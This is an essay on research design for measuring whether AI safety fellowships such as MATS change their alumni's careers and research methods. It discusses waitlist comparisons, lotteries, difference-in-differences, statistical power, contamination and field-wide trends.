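Participants may not know what they would have done without the program, and most were interested in AI safety before they applied. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor thought people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. The survey answer is weak evidence for this at best, since someone might also work unpaid because nobody else offers the same mentorship.

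The audit covered only published evidence. In the comments, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results. ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses and wasn't one of the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment. That assessment had no comparison group either, though ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

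The auditor wanted to know whether programs get people into AI safety careers, but the same comparison group would also work for studying whether alumni use the same methods. After tracing 60 rejected applicants to see where they work, an analyst would need only modest extra work to classify the methods in their papers.

### Objections to a comparison group

Kidd argued that MATS mainly tries to speed up people's entry into the field, so it doesn't need to show that they would never have entered otherwise. The auditor answered that speed is easy to compare, because the date of someone's first safety job is usually public. A study of methods would need more than one follow-up to distinguish faster learning from a lasting effect. If fellows learn a technique they would have picked up a year later anyway, they will look quite different from non-attendees after six months and much the same after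 three years.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good objected that comparing people near the admission line leaves out the participants who matter most. They argued that a course for 15 people exists mainly for the best three, whose impact may exceed that of the other 12 combined. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. The commenter's objection matters less for measuring convergence, which depends on what most alumni do, although a few exceptional alumni could matter a lot if everyone else copies them.

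The auditor also pointed out that placing someone in a job adds little if an equally good person would otherwise have taken it. The same is true of methods. If an organisation hires a MATS graduate to build evaluations in Inspect, the runner-up would probably have used Inspect too. A program could therefore change what its alumni do without changing the mix of work in the field.

### Alumni and other safety researchers

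The easiest approach is to compare alumni papers with papers by safety researchers who never attended a program, since all the data are public. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups would have worked in similar ways without the programs, and they probably wouldn't have. Alumni tend to be early in their careers, while many of the other authors are professors or senior staff at AI companies.

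Matching can remove some of these differences. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI-assisted writing with scientists whose papers showed few. The two groups were matched on career stage, main field, country group and recent productivity. A study of alumni could match on the same things, plus the date of each person's first safety paper.

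Even after matching, the scientists with stronger signs of AI writing had already worked across more fields before 2023, when few people used language models. Without their earlier papers, a reader might have credited the whole difference to AI. Similarly, alumni could differ from their matches in ways that public records don't show, such as how much they worry about AI takeover.

### The same people before and after

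Comparing each person's work before and after the program avoids this problem, because stable interests and talents can't explain a change in their work. But the comparison works only if the person's methods would have stayed the same without the program. That's doubtful for MATS applicants, since people often apply to a fellowship when they want to change direction. A physicist who begins running experiments on language models after MATS may have applied for that reason.

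Adding people who didn't attend gives a better estimate, called a difference in differences:

effect = (alumni after − alumni before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of alumni using a recipe rises from 20% to 50%, while the share among similar non-attendees rises from 15% to 35%. The estimated effect of the program is 30 − 20, or 10 percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, but the analyst has to assume they would have changed by the same amount without the program. If alumni were already moving towards the recipe faster than non-attendees before the program, the estimate will be too high.

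The study of American judges used a version of this design. For fellows who arrive without publications, the "before" figures would have to come from their applications.

### Offered and waitlisted applicants

People on a waitlist make a better comparison group than most, because they wanted to attend and nearly got in. Economists and sociologists have used applicants who narrowly missed out to study research grants and start-up accelerators. The auditor proposed doing the same for AI safety programs, using records the programs already hold. Programs wouldn't have to change how they admit people, but they would need a legal basis, such as new consent, to use old applications for this purpose.

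The analyst should compare everyone who received an offer, including people who turned it down, with everyone on the waitlist. Some of those who declined will have done so because they got a job at an AI company. Dropping them would remove some of the strongest candidates from the offer group but not from the waitlist.

This comparison depends on the two groups having been alike when they applied. In MATS's summer 2026 cohort, they differed at least in their interests. Streams ranked 189 applicants and MATS made 126 offers, which leaves 63 people, the same number as on the waitlist. Of those with offers, 36 (29%) had chosen Theory as one of their tracks, compared with 39 (62%) of the 63 without.

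That is a gap of 33 points before anyone attended. If everyone had kept working on what already interested them, the fellows would later have produced a smaller share of theory than the waitlisted applicants, and it would have looked as though MATS had turned theorists into experimenters. The analyst would therefore have to compare people within each track, or better still within each stream.

The order of candidates near the cutoff also has to be fairly arbitrary, and there is some evidence that it is. MATS found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Those figures exclude rejected applicants, so they probably understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones, but this matters less near the cutoff, where candidates are close together. The auditor also cited a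 senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again in retrospect. One of the two who did best had at first seemed below average.

### A lottery

One commenter on the audit suggested that MATS randomise admission among its best applicants for a single round. Randomising would make the groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure.

Kidd rejected this idea. MATS doesn't pay mentors, who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want only the strongest ones. He thought even slightly worse choices could have serious consequences if only a few years remain before AI matches human abilities. MATS's most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor replied that none of these objections applies to a retrospective study of the waitlist, which takes nothing away from mentors.

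A smaller lottery might be acceptable. In a stream with three places, the mentor could give two to clear favourites and draw the third from four applicants whom the mentor can't rank. If the mentor really can't rank them, choosing at random won't make the selection worse. Another commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate for reaching the final draw, which would make up for some of the lost prestige. Mentors may still believe they can rank the four, and some applicants would feel cheated.

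Another proposal is to assign applicants at random to different programs. This would be hard to organise but would provide unusually good evidence on convergence between programs. If applicants sent to MATS and Pivotal ended up using the same range of methods, the choice of program would matter little for the variety of methods in the field.

### Why the 600-person cut-off is a poor natural experiment

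A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a cut-off score. People who score 69.9 and 70.1 are probably much alike, so if only the higher scorers get in, a sharp difference between the two groups' later work is likely to come from the program. The auditor recommended this design, and MATS's summer 2026 process seems to have a suitable cut-off, since about 600 people advanced based on their composite scores.

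But passing that cutoff only allowed people to apply to streams. Streams ranked none of the very lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way, so applicants just above the cutoff were barely more likely to attend than those just below it. The bottom tenth did better overall, but it probably included people who had advanced through a coding test.

The estimated effect of attending is the jump in the outcome at the line divided by the jump in attendance there. Suppose crossing the line raises the chance of attending from 0 to 2%, and attending makes people 20 percentage points more likely to use a certain recipe. The share using the recipe would then jump by only 0.4 points at the line, and an analyst would need about 245,000 applicants on each side to detect this reliably.

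The cutoff between offers and the waitlist decides who attends. Each stream ranks its own applicants, so this cutoff is not a single score. An analyst could pair the last person who received an offer from each stream with the next person on that stream's list, which would also hold the research area constant. However, this would give only a few dozen pairs per cohort, one for each stream.

### How big a difference could a study detect?

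Even the best of these designs has a problem with numbers. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (this is called power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For the share of people who use a method, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and p is the share of everyone in the study who uses the method. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, which sets the power.

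With MATS's round figure of 120 offers, 63 people on the waitlist, and a method that half of them use, the square root is 0.078 and d is about 0.22. Fellows would have to differ from waitlisted applicants by about 22 percentage points, for example 58% against 36%. The table gives the results for other groups.

| People compared | Offered or admitted | Not offered or not drawn | Smallest detectable difference |
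|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one cohort | 120 | 63 | 22 points |
| Only those who publish, if 60% of each group do | 72 | 38 | 28 points |
| Only those who publish, if 60% of fellows and 40% of the waitlist do | 72 | 25 | 32 points |
| Only those who had chosen Theory | 36 | 39 | 32 points |
| A lottery for one place in each of 40 streams, with three candidates per place | 40 | 80 | 27 points |
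| Four cohorts combined | 480 | 252 | 11 points |

A program could change its fellows' methods a good deal, but by less than 22 points. If the study found no difference in a single cohort, the true difference could still be as large as 15 points in either direction. Commenters on the audit worried that readers would take such a result as proof that a program doesn't work. The study should report the range of plausible effects, not just whether the result is statistically significant.

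Effects on rare methods are even harder to detect. If 10% of the people in the study use a method, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 13 percentage points, but that means about 5% of fellows against 18% of the waitlist. Fellows would have to be less than a third as likely as people on the waitlist to use the method before the study could reliably detect that the program was reducing its use.

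Combining cohorts is the obvious remedy. MATS now runs three a year, so it could reach the last row of the table in little more than a year of admissions, if later waitlists are as long. The auditor suggested pooling several programs, since many have cohorts of 30 or fewer. That would give an average effect, which might hide differences between programs if one narrows its fellows' methods and another broadens them.

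A program can change which methods its fellows use without making them converge. Suppose there are only two recipes, and 60% of fellows and 40% of waitlisted applicants use the first. The program has probably influenced its fellows, but the effective number of recipes is 1.9 in both groups. To test for convergence, the analyst should check whether two randomly chosen fellows are more likely to share a recipe than two randomly chosen waitlisted applicants, using samples of equal size from each group.

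### When the comparison group gets trained too

Applicants who don't get into MATS keep learning about AI safety. They may do SPAR or ARENA instead, or get into MATS on their next attempt. In the count of 647 fellowship profiles, about one person in five had attended more than one program. The auditor cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs in 2026, so ambitious newcomers with no training are likely to become harder to find.

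This contamination makes the program's effect look smaller. Suppose 90% of people with offers attend MATS, while 20% of the waitlist attend later or do something very similar. The share of people who received the training then differs by 70 percentage points between the groups. For the groups to differ by 22 points in their use of a method, the training would have to change people's use of it by 22 / 0.7, or about 31 points.

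The comparison should include waitlisted people who went to another program, because they are probably the keenest, and without them the rest of the waitlist would no longer resemble the fellows. The study should make clear that it measures the effect of an offer from MATS compared with whatever applicants do without one, not the effect of training compared with no training, which could be much larger.

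The groups can also affect each other through the job market. If fellows take most of the junior interpretability jobs, some waitlisted applicants who wanted those jobs will work on something else. The two groups will then use different methods partly because one displaced the other, and an analyst who ignored this would overestimate how much the program changed anyone's approach.

### Studying only people who publish

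Limiting the study to people with papers shrinks the samples and can make the two groups' methods appear to differ when they don't. In an invented example, a group of 100 fellows and a group of 100 waitlisted applicants each include 50 experimenters and 50 theorists, and nobody changes methods. On the waitlist, 60% of the experimenters and 40% of the theorists publish within two years. The program raises the experimenters' rate to 90% by helping them finish their papers, but doesn't change the theorists' rate.

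| Group | Experimenters who publish | Theorists who publish | Experimenters among published authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Fellows | 45 | 20 | 69% |

The program only changed whose work became visible. This makes published fellows seem more inclined towards experiments, and an analyst could easily mistake that for convergence.

The analyst could reduce this bias by asking everyone, published or not, for a short description of their current project. Waitlisted applicants have little reason to reply to a program that turned them down, so one commenter suggested paying them $50 each, or about $3,000 for 63 people. The analyst should also publish the plan before seeing any data. Another commenter warned that a program could otherwise run the analysis privately and share it only if the result was flattering.

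### Is the whole field narrowing?

Alumni could also become more alike because everyone is. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) may have the most relevant recent figures. It measures how much pairs of papers differ, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two papers use the same words in the same proportions. The average distance stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics but fell in nearly a straight line in computer science.

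Most technical alignment research belongs to computer science. If it followed the same trend, alumni papers would have grown more similar over the past few years even without MATS and ARENA. The near-straight line suggests that language models didn't start the decline.

Part of the similarity in some fields comes from standard phrases. In health and life sciences, where the decline in diversity became steeper after 2022, many papers contain the same boilerplate about publishing. The analysis therefore filtered out 105 stock phrases and measured diversity again. Alumni papers may need similar filtering, since many could have near-identical passages on compute budgets or responsible disclosure.

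Narrowing isn't universal, at least in writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths varied as much as before, but papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those from the previous decade. The proposed explanation is that researchers take up AI tools unevenly and edit their output, so published papers needn't be as uniform as a model's raw output.

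Two much larger studies seem to disagree about whether AI narrows science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. It used an embedding model to measure the range of subject matter in samples of papers. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

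Individual scientists who used AI, however, published about three times as many papers a year. The research that grew out of each AI paper was also slightly broader than that from other papers, so a smaller range of follow-on work per paper doesn't explain the narrowing. Hao and colleagues connect it with the amount of data available, which draws scientists who use AI towards the same problems. Alignment researchers could concentrate on the same risks for a similar reason if open models and ready-made test sets exist for some risks and not for others.

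Zheng and colleagues instead tracked 775,323 scientists over time. They fitted a straight line to data from 2011 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. In 2025, the average scientist published in 2.8 fields, 15.6% above that trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. Papers also became less concentrated in a few topics within the major fields.

Both findings could be true, since papers that use AI can cluster more than other papers while scientists in general spread out. Neither study shows that AI caused the difference, and neither is a good guide to alignment. Hao and colleagues left out computer science, and most of the AI papers they studied used methods older than language models. The scientists in the other study worked mostly in biomedicine.

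The field's trend should also be measured among people at a similar career stage to the alumni. Established scientists showed the clearest move into unfamiliar literature, while junior scientists changed little. Most alumni are junior, so comparing them with the whole field could make them seem unusually resistant to change when other newcomers are behaving the same way.

AI coding assistants could also push alumni and non-alumni towards the same methods. If the same assistant suggests the same library and experimental design to everyone, the range of methods should narrow in both groups, starting in the same months. MATS began in 2021 and ChatGPT appeared late in 2022, so a study that only compared alumni before and after those years could hardly separate the effect of MATS from that of AI assistants.

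### Changes in how people publish

AI also affects the number of papers to count. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and people who split one study into several articles. Splitting is another reason to give every alumnus the same total weight.

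The cap hasn't reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. Fellows who work in teams can do this too, but people who work alone can't, so from October 2026 the cap could hold back independent researchers' papers more than alumni papers. Analysts should be careful when comparing monthly counts from before and after that date.

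Two earlier rule changes may matter more for a study of alumni. According to Gault, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. Conceptual work on alignment often takes those forms, so it could disappear from the data even if people keep writing it. In January 2026, arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, when an academic email address had previously been enough. Fellows can ask their mentors, but waitlisted applicants with no contacts in the field may find it harder to get an endorsement, and their work may appear only on a forum or a personal website. Also searching those places would make the comparison fairer.

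### Subtracting the field's trend

Comparing alumni with similar people who did not attend accounts for the field's trend and can reverse the conclusion. The table gives the effective number of recipes in three invented cases. The last column is the change among alumni minus the change among other new researchers.

| Invented case | Alumni | Other new researchers | Change among alumni | Change after subtracting the trend |
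|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both narrow, others faster | 6.0 to 4.5 | 8.0 to 5.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Alumni stay the same, others spread out | 5.0 to 5.0 | 5.0 to 7.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Both narrow from very different levels | 4.0 to 3.0 | 10.0 to 8.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

In the first case, alumni lost 1.5 recipes while other newcomers lost 3.0 over the same period, so the program may have protected some variety, even though the alumni figures alone suggest that it is making people more alike. In the second case, variety seems to have stayed the same among alumni while it grew among everyone else, a difference that the alumni figures alone would not show.

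The result in the third case depends on how the analyst compares the groups. Alumni lost fewer recipes than the others but a larger share of their variety (25% versus 20%). The program therefore looks good if the analyst compares the number of recipes lost, but bad if they compare percentages. The analyst should choose one measure before seeing the results and treat any conclusion that depends on that choice as weak.

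Subtracting the trend can also hide some of the programs' influence, because people outside them use their materials. Suppose that, in the first case, ARENA's free exercises caused 1.0 of the 3.0 drop among other researchers. Without the exercises, the others would have lost only 2.0, and the alumni's apparent advantage would have been 0.5 instead of 1.5. Researchers who have never used the programs' materials would give a trend less affected by the programs, but they would probably be further from alignment research and less like alumni in other ways.
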